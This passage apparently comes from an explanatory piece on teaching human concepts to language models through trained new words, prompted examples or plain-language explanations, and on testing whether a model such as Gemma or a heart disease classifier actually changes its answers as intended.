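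average of *f*(*x*, *M*′(*x*)) > average of *f*(*x*, *M*(*x*))

on new inputs *x*, without unwanted changes elsewhere.

People can convey a human concept to a model by training a new word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a word to mean variety and had Gemma repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma normally favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including the right number. The new word made its guesses much more varied. The rest of the model stayed the same, so its behaviour changed only when somebody used the word.

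Whether a model learns from a prompt alone depends on the model and the concept. In the later experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned several concepts quite well from ten examples in a prompt. On the small Gemma model, this worked far less well than training a new word. In a separate test with five examples in the prompt, Gemma gave short answers 92 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent using the trained word. The concept of answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability is harder to convey, and there the prompt succeeded 28 percent of the time and the trained word 67 percent.

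Explanations in words can work too. In the plug-in tests, the longer descriptions usually worked when Gemma received them as instructions. But the example of "lack" shows that a person can't reliably tell whether an explanation will work by reading it.

The explanation here is about what the person means, so faithfulness to the model's internals is not the standard for judging it. Suppose a cardiologist tells the heart disease model that a normal resting heart trace doesn't rule out disease. The model may repeat this correctly and go on answering as before, or it may start answering "yes" for nearly everyone with a normal trace. She can check for both problems by testing it on new patients with normal traces, some with heart disease and some without, and then on patients whose answers her explanation should not have changed.
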